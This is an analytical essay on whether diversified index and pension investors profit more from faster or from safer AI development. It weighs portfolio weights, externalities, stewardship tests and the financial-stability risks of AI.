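# Do diversified investors gain more from faster AI or from safer AI?

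## What is a universal owner, and why does AI divide its interests?

A universal owner is an investor large, long-lived and diversified enough that its returns follow the economy as a whole. Big pension funds are the usual example. Since the 1990s, some scholars and funds have argued that such an owner has a financial reason to restrain any company whose conduct harms the rest of its holdings. AI complicates that argument because the companies that might need restraint now make up a large part of those holdings, and shareholders may profit when AI takes over work that companies pay people to do. So it is not obvious whether a universal owner gains more from faster or safer AI.

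### What a saver in an index fund owns

About 56% of US households own investment funds, according to the *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* from ICI, the American fund industry's trade body (2026). The median household with mutual funds has $125,000 in them. Suppose such a household holds it all in Vanguard's Total Stock Market fund, which covers nearly every stock an investor can buy on US exchanges. Based on the fund's published holdings at the end of June 2026 (Vanguard, 2026), the household owned about $8,000 of the chip designer Nvidia, $7,400 of Apple, $6,500 of Google's parent Alphabet, $4,750 of Microsoft and $4,000 of Amazon. The ten largest holdings came to just under $42,000. The other $83,000 or so was spread over more than 3,500 stocks, averaging about $24 each. Of the full $125,000, roughly $12,500 was in financial companies, $11,400 in health care and $4,000 in energy.

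Those proportions come from the market index that the fund copies, not from a choice by anyone at Vanguard. A market index is a basket of securities that represents a market. *Index Funds*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that many indexes weight each company by its market capitalisation, which is the share price times the number of shares. A company's weight is its portion of the index's total market capitalisation. If Nvidia's price rises faster than the rest of the market, Nvidia becomes a larger part of the household's savings without anyone deciding that it should.

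The attraction of owning so many companies is diversification. *Asset Allocation and Diversification*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, describes this as spreading investments among and within asset classes so that no single security can do too much damage. Suppose each company's return has a part shared with the whole market, with variance M, and a part unrelated to any other company's, with variance S, where variance measures how widely returns swing. The return on money split equally among n companies then has a variance of M + S/n. With thousands of companies, S/n is close to zero, but M is unchanged. Diversification therefore nearly eliminates company-specific risk (S), such as a failed drug trial, but does not reduce systematic risk (M), such as a recession or a pandemic, which hits the whole market at once.

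Index funds do not split money equally among companies, and a few very large holdings leave some company-specific risk. Vanguard (2026) warns in the same fund's September fact sheet that tracking the index could make the fund "nondiversified" under US investment law. A "diversified investor" here means one whose holdings cover the whole market, even if a few companies make up much of it.

### From saver to universal owner

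Systematic risk can come from outside the portfolio or from companies within it. The economist Helbling (2010) notes in *What Are Externalities?* that decisions to produce or invest often affect people who had no part in the transaction. An externality is a cost or benefit that a company's conduct places on others and that the company does not bear itself. An investor who owns only that company avoids these costs, but one who owns every company bears them through the rest of the portfolio. In *Pension Funds as Universal Owners*, the investment consultant Urwin (2011) quotes a list of the forms these costs take for other companies in the portfolio: insurance premiums, taxes, higher input prices and the physical cost of disasters.

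The household is exposed to those costs just as a giant pension fund is, but it lacks influence. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Universal Owners* points out that a small fund acting alone pays the full cost and receives only a small share of the benefit, so it is tempted to leave the work to others. A universal owner is big enough for its share to matter. Urwin adds a second condition, that the owner adapts its strategy to its position, and insists that the motive is financial and any benefit to the wider world is a by-product.

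A universal owner acts mainly through stewardship, which here means using votes, meetings and public positions to influence companies and policy. The Financial Reporting Council, Britain's accounting and governance regulator, defines stewardship more broadly to include how investors allocate capital. In *The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025), it also asks investors to identify and respond to market-wide risks that diversification cannot reduce.

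At least one fund manager has drawn the connection to AI. Railpen manages more than £34 billion for over 350,000 members of British railway pension schemes and calls itself a universal owner. Its *Achieving effective AI governance* argues that AI could change how whole economies work over the long term, and that long-term investors must therefore deal with both its risks and its opportunities.

Railpen wants some acceleration and some caution, which is a reason not to think of the two as separate camps. Acceleration means faster development and deployment of more capable AI than would otherwise happen. Caution means spending on safety, testing or delay that lowers the chance of harm and may slow AI down. Both are matters of degree, and caution can range from an extra week of testing to a year's delay. Some safety work barely slows AI down, and some may even speed up adoption if customers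 were holding back because they lacked trust. The useful question is whether a bit more caution would make the portfolio worth more or less, given how fast AI is moving and how much care its makers already take.

### Whose interest?

People who argue about this often confuse four interests. Suppose an AI company could spend six more months testing a system that does the work of insurance claims clerks.

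The company weighs the sales, and perhaps the lead, that it would lose through the delay against only the share of a failure's harm that it would bear itself. Its directors have to reason this way. A lecture review from the European Corporate Governance Institute cites a 2024 Delaware ruling, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, which reinforced the principle that directors owe their duty to their own company, not to its diversified shareholders.

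The investor's interest depends on the total effect across every company in the portfolio, which can be quite different from the effect on the company alone. If customers go to a listed rival during the six-month delay, the company loses their business, but an investor who also owns the rival loses almost nothing. The portfolio also includes insurers, which wait half a year longer to cut the cost of processing claims, and businesses that would suffer if the system were faulty.

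A fund's beneficiaries are the people for whom it invests, such as members of a pension scheme. They have interests apart from their portfolios, a point that *Universal Owners and Climate Change* (Gosling, 2024) attributes to the law scholar Jeffrey Gordon. For example, a claims clerk's pension fund can gain from the AI system that ends her job. Whether that gain makes up for her lost wages depends on how much she has saved and how many years of work she had left.

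Society includes people who don't own funds. More than four in ten US households own none, according to ICI, and most of the world's people have no stake in the American market. What happens to them affects the portfolio only if it changes some company's profits. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but grave outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. A fund that held the winning companies might still report excellent returns, at least for a time. Britain's official definition of stewardship has also narrowed. The Financial Reporting Council's *UK Stewardship Code* (2023), a summary of the code's 2020 edition, described stewardship as "leading to sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society". The 2026 definition mentions only value for clients and beneficiaries,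 though under the surrounding text investors should still consider the economy, the environment and society, because beneficiaries depend on them.

### The portfolio's interest as an inequality

Of the four, the portfolio's interest is the easiest to write down. Gosling, who studies investors' legal duties, gives the rule in words. Asset owners should use their influence to reduce market-wide risks, even at a cost to particular companies, provided that this cost and the cost of acting are smaller than the gain to the rest of the portfolio. Applied to a cautious measure on AI, and leaving aside the cost of acting, the rule becomes:

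(1 − w)y + dL > wx

where

- w is the AI companies' combined weight in the portfolio;
- x is the percentage of their value that the AI companies lose because of the measure;
- y is the percentage that all the other companies gain because of it, which may be negative;
- d is the fall in the probability of a market-wide loss;
- L is the fraction of the portfolio that this loss would destroy.

The right-hand side is what the portfolio loses on its AI holdings. The left-hand side is what it gains on its other holdings plus the damage it avoids on average, which is the fall in the probability of a loss times the size of that loss. When the left side is larger, the portfolio gains overall from caution.

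The sign of w is not much in dispute, since an index investor cannot hold a negative stake in a company. The dispute is over which companies to count. Nvidia clearly counts. Whether to include Apple, Tesla, or a power company whose growth comes from data centres is a matter of judgement, and the choice also changes x and y.

Delay and testing add costs, which would make x positive, but x could be negative if a measure prevents a costly failure or holds back a race in which every AI company spends heavily to keep up with the others. The AI companies themselves would then gain from caution. Railpen recalls the day when Google's shares fell 9%, about $100 billion of market value, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error, though a single day's fall is weak evidence about lasting value. BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico is a more severe example from another industry. By Urwin's account,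 BP's market value at one point fell by around half.

The sign of y is the most contested. Other companies gain from caution if it spares them cyberattacks, faulty software or sudden disruption, but they lose if it delays tools that would cut their costs. The share market has already split along these lines. *Concentration risk* (Odendaal, 2026), a commentary by an investment strategist at Old Mutual Wealth, describes spectacular gains in chip makers' shares while software companies' shares came under pressure from fears that AI would upset their business. Slower AI might therefore help a software company and hurt a retailer that hopes to automate its back office. Because y is an average over thousands of companies, it can be near zero even when many of them gain or lose a lot.

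Caution is meant to lower the chance of harm, so d should be positive, but it could turn negative in two ways. First, restraint at listed companies might shift the work to less careful private or state-owned developers. According to Gosling, critics of universal ownership already make this objection about carbon emissions. Second, if the market-wide loss in question is a crash in share prices, a strict enough measure could cause one.

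L, like w, cannot be negative. Its size depends on the event considered, which could range from a bad year in the stock market to a catastrophe after which share prices would hardly matter.

The formula uses averages, so it understates how much a rare, very large loss matters to a fund that has to pay pensions every month. Also, x and y must exclude any change in share prices that comes from the lower risk of a market-wide loss, or the calculation counts that benefit twice. Gosling treats the question of whether investors could bring the measure about at all as a separate test.

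### The case for caution and the case for speed

The argument for caution starts from the damage that AI companies can do to other companies, which a universal owner also owns. An AI company that releases a flawed system keeps the revenue, while the banks, hospitals and utilities that rely on the system pay for much of the harm. A company that ignores those costs will move faster than a universal owner would like. The law professor Condon argues in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2021) that diversified investors should rationally want the companies they own to internalise, or take account of, the harm they do to one another. Selling the AI companies does not solve the problem, because the damage also lowers the value of the investor's remaining shares. Waiting does not solve it either for a fund that will still be paying pensions in forty years. Gosling notes that two advocates of this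 approach, Jon Lukomnik and James Hawley, already list AI among the systemic risks that investors should work to reduce, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. In the terms of the inequality, y is positive, and L is so large that even a small d is worth paying for.

The argument for speed is also financial. Universal owners hold the AI winners in proportion to how much those companies have won. Vanguard's *Index Funds Quarterly Review Q2 2026* (2026) credits optimism about AI, together with solid earnings, for a quarter in which the Total Stock Market fund returned 15.65%. The household with $125,000 at the end of June had about $108,000 three months earlier. Universal owners also own the employers. When AI does a job for less than the wage, the company keeps the difference unless competition forces it to pass the savings on to customers, and an index investor gets a small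 share of what each automating company keeps. Much of the damage also cancels out within the portfolio, since an AI product that takes a software maker's customers moves money from one holding to another. This argument is closer to how most investors talk. Cambria Allan Retzlaff, who heads the Principles for Responsible Investment, an international investor network, says on the network's podcast, *The Responsibility of Investing*, that most of the conversation in financial markets has been about AI as a sector to invest in. On this view, wx is large and y is negative, so the whole benefit of caution has to come from dL, and an investor who doubts that any available measure would lower the risk has no financial reason to ask for one.

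## When does owning the whole market make restraint pay?

A shareholder who owns every company wants each one to do whatever makes the whole portfolio worth most, even if that company could make more money by doing something else. Hansen and Lott (1996), in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers*, derive this from the premises that shareholders hold diversified portfolios and that companies impose externalities on one another. A decision that adds to one company's value may then take more from the others.

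*Controlling Externalities* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2023) gives the example of a company that is worth $110 if it pollutes freely and $100 if it scales down. The pollution costs other listed companies $12, and scaling down avoids that loss. An investor who owns only the polluter prefers the $110, but one who owns the whole market also bears the $12 loss, which leaves $98, and so wants the company to scale down.

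According to Hansen and Lott, any kind of externality can give a diversified owner a reason to care how a company affects others. It can be physical, like smoke, or work through prices, as when a company undercuts a rival, and it can pass between competitors or between a supplier and its customers. This matters for AI because many of its effects on other companies come through prices and lost business. Dharmapala and Khanna point out that when a company's activity benefits others, an owner with all her money in that company will do too little of it, and a diversified owner would want more. A diversified owner's portfolio therefore gains from restraint only where the net effect on other companies is harmful.

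### Two oil companies in a large portfolio

Condon applied this reasoning to climate change to explain why institutional investors press companies to cut emissions. By the 2019 season of shareholder meetings, 360 of these investors, with $34 trillion in assets, had joined Climate Action 100+, a campaign for long-term cuts. This is puzzling under standard theory, which holds that shareholders want each company to maximise its own value, and that widely diversified shareholders are poor monitors of any company.

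Condon's explanation is self-interest. Climate damage reaches the whole economy, and diversified investors own part of the companies that produce the emissions, so they can press those companies to emit less.

To see whether this could pay, Condon imagines that the asset manager BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron each to cut emissions by 40%, and that each share price falls by 20% as a result. BlackRock loses $6.3 billion. Condon estimates the benefit with DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the world economy, by comparing a business-as-usual run with one that removes 1% of industrial emissions each year until 2100. The cuts avoid $9.7 billion in damage to BlackRock's portfolio, added up over a hundred years and discounted at 7%. So restraint leaves the portfolio $3.4 billion better off.

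The subtraction is right, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the two share prices fell by 31% instead of 20%, the loss would equal the avoided damage. The gain also disappears if other producers replace a little over a third of the emissions that Exxon and Chevron give up, because the avoided damage then shrinks to $6.3 billion, the same as the loss. Kahan and Rock (2023) make this objection in general terms, arguing that universal owners bear the losses and get nothing in return if competitors fill the gap. Condon calls the example an oversimplification and says a full treatment would have to model supply and demand.

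However, some of the choices behind the $9.7 billion figure bias it against Condon's conclusion. Discounting at 7% makes $100 of damage fifty years from now worth about $3.40 today. Nordhaus's work, as Gosling notes, is a common starting point for economists who think that warming of 3°C or more would be optimal. A model with higher damages would have made restraint look better.

It is harder to establish whether these investors are motivated by portfolio value. Condon offers two pieces of evidence that they are. Index funds have been among the most vocal in asking companies to disclose climate risk, although they cannot sell a company's shares if they dislike what it discloses. And shareholders with concentrated holdings support climate resolutions less than institutions do, which would be odd if the resolutions were good for the oil companies themselves. But Gosling cites other explanations.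 The law scholar Lund thinks the biggest managers are trying to please their clients, and Goshen and Hamdani suspect that marketing often matters more than real-world effects. BlackRock would also receive very little of the $3.4 billion. Most of it would go to clients, and as Dharmapala and Khanna observe, a $1 billion rise in a fund's value does not bring its manager $1 billion in fees.

### Reducing risk at the cost of returns

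Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, reaches a similar position from portfolio theory. Investors care about risk as well as expected returns, and because they can diversify away company-specific risk, the market generally rewards them only for bearing systematic risk. An index fund that works to improve one company's performance is therefore mostly wasting its effort, because any company-specific gain barely affects a portfolio of thousands of holdings. Gordon concludes that such funds should direct their stewardship at systematic risk, and proposes climate change, financial instability and social instability as targets.

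One of Gordon's examples is a bank whose failure could cause losses across an entire portfolio. Activist shareholders want it to take greater risks for higher returns, and its management resists. An index fund might rightly vote with management even if the activists' plan would be good for the bank.

Some invented numbers show how this differs from Condon's calculation. Suppose the bank makes up 1% of the portfolio and the riskier plan would raise its value by 10%, adding 0.1% to the portfolio. The plan also adds a quarter of a percentage point to the probability of a crisis that would destroy 40% of the portfolio, for an expected loss of 0.1%. An investor who looks only at averages is indifferent, while one who dislikes risk votes against the plan. Gordon accepts that lowering systematic risk may lower expected returns, so this argument can justify some cautious measures on AI that are expected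 to lose more dollars than they save.

Gordon also says that reducing systematic risk involves no conflict between investors and society, since economy-wide damage hurts employees and consumers too. This is convincing for a banking crisis but less so for AI, because replacing workers could hurt employees while making shareholders richer.

Gordon does not think universal owners can substitute for governments, since share ownership is heavily skewed and much of the economy is not listed on stock markets.

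### Gosling's two tests

A sound theory does not show that any particular campaign is worth running. Gosling proposes two tests for that, and a campaign must pass both:

- **Test A:** is there a credible path, backed by evidence, from reducing the risk to better risk-adjusted returns for the whole portfolio?
- **Test B:** is there evidence that investors have the tools to bring about the reduction without exposing their clients to excessive costs and risks?

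Gosling puts these questions to asset owners such as pension funds, which owe the duty to beneficiaries. Managers such as BlackRock carry out the owners' mandates. The owners need a sincere and well-grounded belief that the goal serves their beneficiaries and that they can help achieve it, but they do not have to turn out to be right.

Gosling then applies the tests to the most common climate goal among investors, limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. On Test A, the economic case for some action is strong. In the studies that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could compare, holding warming below 2°C instead of 3°C raised world output in 2100 by 2% to 13%. The case for the last half degree is less clear. The gain from going from 2°C to below 1.5°C was under 5% in every study, with a median of around 2%, and he suspects that such estimates leave out some of the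 costs of a very fast transition.

Share value also differs from output. Markets discount distant damage heavily, and the worst of it will fall on poor countries that contribute little to the revenues of listed companies. Gosling cites the law scholar Tallarita's calculation that India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, which have over half the world's people, provide 8% of the portfolio revenues of BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds.

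When investment firms model share prices directly, stricter climate action often looks worse for the portfolio. In 2021 the fund manager abrdn estimated that shares were about 1% overvalued if governments kept to current policies, 3% if the world limited warming to 2°C, and 5% if it reached net zero emissions by 2050. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, estimated that the transition would cost its portfolio 1% if warming was held to 3°C, 4% at 2°C, and 8% at 1.5°C. It estimated that the physical damage from roughly 4°C of warming would cost only 4%. This is largely because companies pay for the transition early and the damage comes late.

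Gosling agrees with critics who call these models complacent. Another study he cites finds that keeping warming below 2°C instead of letting it reach 4°C would prevent the loss of over 60% of world output by 2100. Because the estimates differ so much, a trustee could reasonably doubt that 1.5°C is the best goal for the portfolio.

Test B is at least as hard to pass. Private and state-owned producers can replace whatever output listed companies cut. Directors also owe a duty to their own company, which Kahan and Rock call the "single firm focus" of corporate law. And investors who arrange their portfolios around 1.5°C may lose money if governments let the world miss the target. Gosling concludes from his review of the research that investors have extremely limited power over the climate outcome.

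Diversified owners may still have some influence. Dharmapala and Khanna describe a study by Azar and colleagues, who found that companies' emissions tended to fall as the three biggest index fund managers came to own more of their shares. The pattern held even when ownership changed only because a company had moved between indexes, which makes it less likely that the managers were just buying cleaner companies. However, the evidence from index changes covers only American companies, and a measurable fall in emissions is far less than control over global warming.

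Gosling accepts that runaway warming would be so damaging that an investor can pursue climate goals in good faith. But he recommends modest steps: engagement that fits a company's own financial success, support for better public policy, a small allocation to investments that reduce climate risk, and better modelling of the risks. By the same logic, a fund that asked AI companies for more thorough testing would pass both tests more easily than one that asked them to stop development for a year. The testing would cost the companies less, and their directors could defend it as good for the business.

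### Who can restrain a controlled company?

Many of the best-known technology companies have a controlling shareholder. Dharmapala and Khanna count Facebook, Amazon, Netflix and Google among them, and all but Netflix are now major AI developers. An index fund can argue with a controlling shareholder but cannot outvote one, and it can hardly threaten to sell, because its job is to hold the whole market.

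The controller's other holdings therefore matter a great deal. Dharmapala and Khanna calculated how much of each controller's personal wealth was in the company's own shares at 24 large technology companies. The average was 65%, and at Amazon and Facebook it was over 90%. Many controllers hold shares with extra votes, so they could diversify without giving up control, but they mostly have not.

In another of their examples, a controller owns 60% of one company and 7% of each of ten others. Her company could spend $110 on precautions that would spare each of the others a loss of $100. Her share of the cost is $66 and her share of the damage is $70, so she has a reason to pay for the precautions. If she owned only 6% of the others, her share of the damage would be $60, and she would be better off letting them lose $1,000 in total. A controller with almost nothing invested elsewhere has even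 less reason to pay for the precautions.

*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the case behind the 2024 Delaware ruling on directors' duties, centred on this conflict. In the October 2022 complaint, the plaintiff accused Meta's directors of ignoring the costs that the company imposes on its shareholders' other investments. The plaintiff argued that this favoured the few people, including the chief executive, who held concentrated positions in high-voting stock.

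If diversified shareholders succeed in pressing a company to show restraint, a less cautious owner might buy it. Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that a private equity fund could buy a polluter that had cut output to please its diversified owners, take it off the stock market, and run it at full output for several years before reselling it. They conclude that controlling shareholders usually have weak financial reasons to limit the harm their companies do to others, and that government regulation is therefore important.

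### Central companies, and what defenders reply

Enriques and Romano (2022), in *Rewiring Corporate Law for an Interconnected World*, are more hopeful about diversified shareholders, but only at certain companies. Shareholders agree on most decisions. Someone who owns one company and someone who owns them all will both oppose a wasteful project and support a profitable merger. When the two disagree, Enriques and Romano usually side with the owner of the single company, because managers know their own business better than a distant fund does and because the side effects of a company's decisions are normally local.

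The exception is a small group of "central" companies, whose troubles can spread through the economy. Enriques and Romano cite the economist Gabaix, who found that shocks to the 100 largest American companies explain about a third of the swings in national output. They also note that in 2008 the head of Ford asked Congress to rescue Ford's competitors. The car makers shared more than 90% of their suppliers, so a rival's bankruptcy could have halted Ford's production within days. At companies like these, Enriques and Romano would give more say to shareholders who care about their whole portfolio.

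They argue that shareholders and governments can make up for each other's weaknesses, in response to the objection that dangers on this scale are a job for governments. Large shareholders often know more than officials about how a company could reduce a risk at the lowest cost. They also own companies in many countries, whereas a national government has too little incentive to prevent harm abroad. Governments can protect consumers and unlisted businesses, which shareholders tend to overlook.

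Frederick Alexander goes further in a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, arguing that investors' duty to their beneficiaries may require them to act on the costs one company imposes on others. Alexander heads The Shareholder Commons, a non-profit that advocates for diversified shareholders. Most of a typical portfolio's performance comes from the market as a whole and relatively little from the choice of companies, so those costs matter more to most investors than how well the company itself does. Companies will not solve the problem themselves, because each faces a prisoner's dilemma. Cutting corners can be a company's most profitable choice whatever its competitors do, even if they all end up worse off when everyone does it.

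Alexander's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks investors have no business raising these matters, but it is a weaker answer to doubts about their power. The prisoner's dilemma explains why someone with an interest in the competitors' combined outcome has to step in. Investors can end it only if they can influence enough of the competitors, including unlisted companies and those with a controlling shareholder.

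### What the climate case took for granted

The case for universal ownership was relatively strong in the oil example because the harm had a price, it fell on the investor's other holdings, and the companies that investors wanted to restrain were a small part of the portfolio. All three assumptions are harder to defend for AI, especially the last.

Climate damage is hard to price, and estimates vary widely, but economists can at least work from emissions to temperatures and from temperatures to lost output, and can check parts of that chain against measurements. AI has no accepted equivalent of DICE. An investor who wants to know what six months of extra testing would be worth has to guess both how much it would reduce the probability of a disaster and how large the disaster would be. AI is easier in one respect, because its harm may arrive much sooner than most climate damage, so discounting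 shrinks it less. At a 7% annual discount rate, $100 of damage five years away is worth $71 today.

The assumption that harm falls on an investor's other holdings leaves out how those holdings benefit from the activity that causes it. Condon's example does not count what airlines and manufacturers, which gain from cheap oil, would lose if oil became more expensive. That omission would be far more serious for AI, because the companies that may suffer from faulty or disruptive systems are also the customers that expect to save money by using them. Other harms, such as lost wages, may barely affect the portfolio.

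Whether restraint pays depends most on how much of the portfolio the restrained companies make up. Enriques and Romano put BlackRock's assets at about $7.5 trillion, so the two oil holdings Condon discusses were around 0.4% of the total. Even if only half of those assets were shares, the figure would be under 1%. A 20% fall in both oil companies would cost less than 0.1% of BlackRock's total assets, and tiny gains across the other holdings could make up for it. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, made up about 19% of Vanguard's Total Stock Market fund in June 2026. The same 20% fall would cost that fund 3.7% of its value. To make up for it, the other companies would have to gain about 4.6% on average, or the risk of a market-wide loss would have to fall by an equivalent amount. However, companies of this size are also likely to be central in Enriques and Romano's sense, and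 a serious failure at one of them could cost the portfolio more than 3.7%.

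## How much of a diversified portfolio depends on AI, and which way does that push?

The 19% figure for Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon comes from a fund that owns only American shares, and there is no obvious reason to stop counting at four companies. Estimates of how much of an index or a pension fund depends on AI run from 8% to 44%, depending mostly on which companies are counted and what else is in the portfolio.

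### Which companies count?

In *What do investors believe about AI?*, Caldecott (2026) uses a fairly short list of companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. Together they make up about a fifth of MSCI World, an index of larger companies in developed countries.

Goldman Sachs estimates that companies supplying AI infrastructure make up about 40% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. These include chip makers and hyperscalers, which run very large cloud data centres. The estimate appears in 赵's *如何回避AI？* ("How to avoid AI?"), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg article from September 2026. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* gives a slightly higher figure, roughly 44% of the S&P 500 in 2025. The Bank's staff argue that anyone studying a fall in AI shares has to look at the whole chain, from chip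 makers to cloud providers and model developers.

Some of the gap between a fifth and 44% is geographical, because MSCI World also contains European and Japanese companies, which dilute the American giants' share. The rest comes from differing definitions of what counts as AI-related, and including or excluding a single company can change the figure a lot. Caldecott leaves out Apple, while the Equable Institute, which studies American public pensions, counts both Apple and Tesla. The ten largest holdings in Vanguard's fund made up about a third of its value in June, but less than 28% without Apple. "A third of the index" is therefore the ten largest companies' share, and only a rough estimate of AI's.

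### From a share index to a pension fund

Pension funds also own bonds, property, infrastructure and stakes in private companies, so the AI giants make up a smaller part of their portfolios than of a share index. Equable estimates that the 25 largest American public pension funds held between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related companies at the end of June 2026. Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms' AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions'* lists the ten most exposed funds, which had between 10.4% (CalPERS, California's fund for public employees) and 18.7% (Colorado's fund) of their total assets in these companies. Fifteen companies accounted for about 85% of the AI-related holdings.

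These figures are probably too low, because Equable does not fully count private companies or AI companies' debt. The Los Angeles County pension fund, LACERA, tried to count more. Its staff reviewed its holdings one by one and made a separate top-down estimate with the index provider MSCI, but could only narrow the share of the fund linked to AI to between 8% and 19%.

AI's share of the bond market is even harder to measure. Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, attributes nearly half of this year's new investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default) to AI. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of the Federal Reserve's November *Financial Stability Report*, gives the Fed's figure as about 31%, up from less than 6% in 2023. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's as only about 8%. The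 Bank counts only bonds from hyperscalers (the largest cloud computing companies), while the Fed counts all borrowing for advanced computing. The Fed also excludes banks and other financial companies from total borrowing, which raises AI's share.

All three percentages are for new bonds. A bond index fund also holds debt from earlier years, when AI companies borrowed much less, so AI makes up a smaller part of the fund. Apollo estimates that AI takes 87% of venture capital, the money that goes into young private companies, but venture capital is usually a small part of a pension fund.

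A broad portfolio does lose some of its protection, because the same company can turn up in several parts of it. Alphabet, for example, has shares worth about $4 trillion, $130 billion of outstanding debt, and infrastructure that connects more than 30 data centres. JPMorgan strategist Thomas Salopek built four model portfolios of the kind that institutions hold and found that the returns on all four had moved noticeably with AI-related risks in recent years. AI is adding to systematic risk, the M in the earlier variance formula.

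### The newest AI companies are entering the indexes

Until this year, index funds could not buy shares in the leading specialist AI developers directly, because none was publicly listed. SpaceX began trading in June 2026. It joined the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, about a week later and the Nasdaq-100 within a month, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026). Both index providers had changed their rules earlier in the year to admit large, newly listed companies sooner.

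Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, followed on 19 November. By 3 December it was worth $1.58 trillion, slightly less than Meta. MSCI planned to add it on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). It could enter the Russell 1000 after trading closes on 11 December, and MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that it will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December.

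The S&P 500 is slower to add new listings. A company's shares must have traded for 12 months, which rules out SpaceX until June 2027. In *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)*, Terzo (2026) warns savers that the rule also keeps Anthropic out for at least a year. OpenAI has not listed yet, though Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, expects it to be next. Two savers who both think they own "the market" may therefore have quite different stakes in AI developers.

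Index funds will start with small stakes in Anthropic. Berenberg, a bank, estimated that index funds could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in the first month, little more than 1% of the company's value in early December. One reason is that many indexes count only the shares that outsiders are free to trade. Alphabet, worth about $4 trillion, makes up around 5% of Vanguard's fund, so Anthropic would make up roughly 2% of a similar fund if the index counted nearly all of Anthropic's shares.

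The weight can also change quickly. Anthropic's shares still closed below their $83 offer price on 25 November, then gained nearly 50% in six trading days.

### How much the other companies would have to gain

Suppose a cautious measure does nothing to the risk of a market-wide loss, so that d in the earlier inequality is zero. The portfolio then comes out ahead only if the other companies gain, on average, more than

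wx / (1 − w)

where w is again the AI companies' weight and x their percentage loss. If AI is a fifth of the portfolio, each dollar in AI companies has four dollars elsewhere to make up its losses. If AI is a third, it has only two. So when AI companies lose 10%, the others must gain 2.5% if AI is a fifth and 5% if it is a third.

| Portfolio and count | AI weight | Gain needed elsewhere if AI companies lose 10% |
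|---|---|---|
| LACERA, low estimate | 8% | 0.9% |
| CalPERS, Equable's count | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| Colorado's public fund, Equable's count | 18.7% | 2.3% |
| MSCI World, Caldecott's seven companies | about 20% | 2.5% |
| Vanguard's fund, ten largest holdings | about 33% | 5% |
| S&P 500, Goldman Sachs's count | about 40% | 6.7% |
| S&P 500, Bank of England staff's count | about 44% | 7.9% |

If the ten largest holdings in Vanguard's fund fell 10%, the household with $125,000 in the fund would lose about $4,200. To make up that loss, its holdings in the other companies, which average $24 each, would have to gain an average of about $1.20 each.

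For a diversified investor to break even, a measure that cost the AI companies 10% of their value would have to raise the value of the other companies by 5%. If a typical company's shares cost 20 times its annual profit, that 5% equals a full year's profit. The measure would have to save each of the other companies that much, for example by preventing cyberattacks or failures of AI systems. A round of testing that cost the AI companies 1% would need to save the others only about a tenth of a year's profit.

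Counting more companies as AI makes caution look worse in the table, but this is partly an illusion. Suppose a testing rule takes 10% off seven companies that make up a fifth of the portfolio, for a loss of 2%. If an analyst counts twice as many companies as AI, the group becomes 40% of the portfolio. If the rule doesn't affect the added companies, the group's average loss falls to 5%, and the portfolio still loses 2%. The bottom rows apply only to a measure that hurts that many companies. A few weeks of extra testing probably wouldn't, but a halt to data-centre construction might, because it would hit chip makers and their suppliers as well as the developers.

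The top rows can mislead in the other direction, because owning bonds and property can reduce a fund's loss without making caution easier to justify. If a pension fund has 12% in AI companies, 38% in other shares, and 50% in bonds and property, a 10% loss on the AI companies costs it 1.2% of its value. If all its other assets could gain from caution, a rise of 1.4% in them would make up the loss. But if safer AI does little for the bonds and property, the other shares must gain 3.2%, the same as in a portfolio of shares alone with 24% in AI.

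### How an AI crash could spread

The calculation so far leaves out the danger that AI shares crash for financial reasons. Central banks devoted much of their November 2026 reports to this danger. Investors' expectations of AI companies' future earnings had swung repeatedly since July, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). According to the summary in 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), share prices remained high on some measures even after sharp falls, and they depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits that investors expected from AI. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) calls those earnings expectations "very ambitious".

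The Fed's evidence is more mixed. Share prices were above their historical median relative to earnings, and the extra return investors could expect from shares over safe bonds was near the bottom of its historical range. But prices had fallen over the past year relative to forecast profits, because analysts had raised their forecasts. High prices may be justified, but they have further to fall if the forecasts are wrong.

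Debt could make a fall worse. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The Fed thinks the pace of data-centre investment may soon overtake that of the telecoms boom of the 1990s. One difference is that hyperscalers have strong cash flows, which reduced their need to borrow, at least until this year.

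Much of what the companies owe does not appear as debt. They have promised to rent data centres and buy equipment for years ahead, and some have guaranteed other companies' obligations. In a November speech, the Fed governor Michael Barr put these commitments at more than $3 trillion. He said that complicated financing could make it harder to tell who would bear the losses (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026). The Bank of England's figure for hyperscalers is just over $4 trillion, but it also includes ordinary debt (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026).

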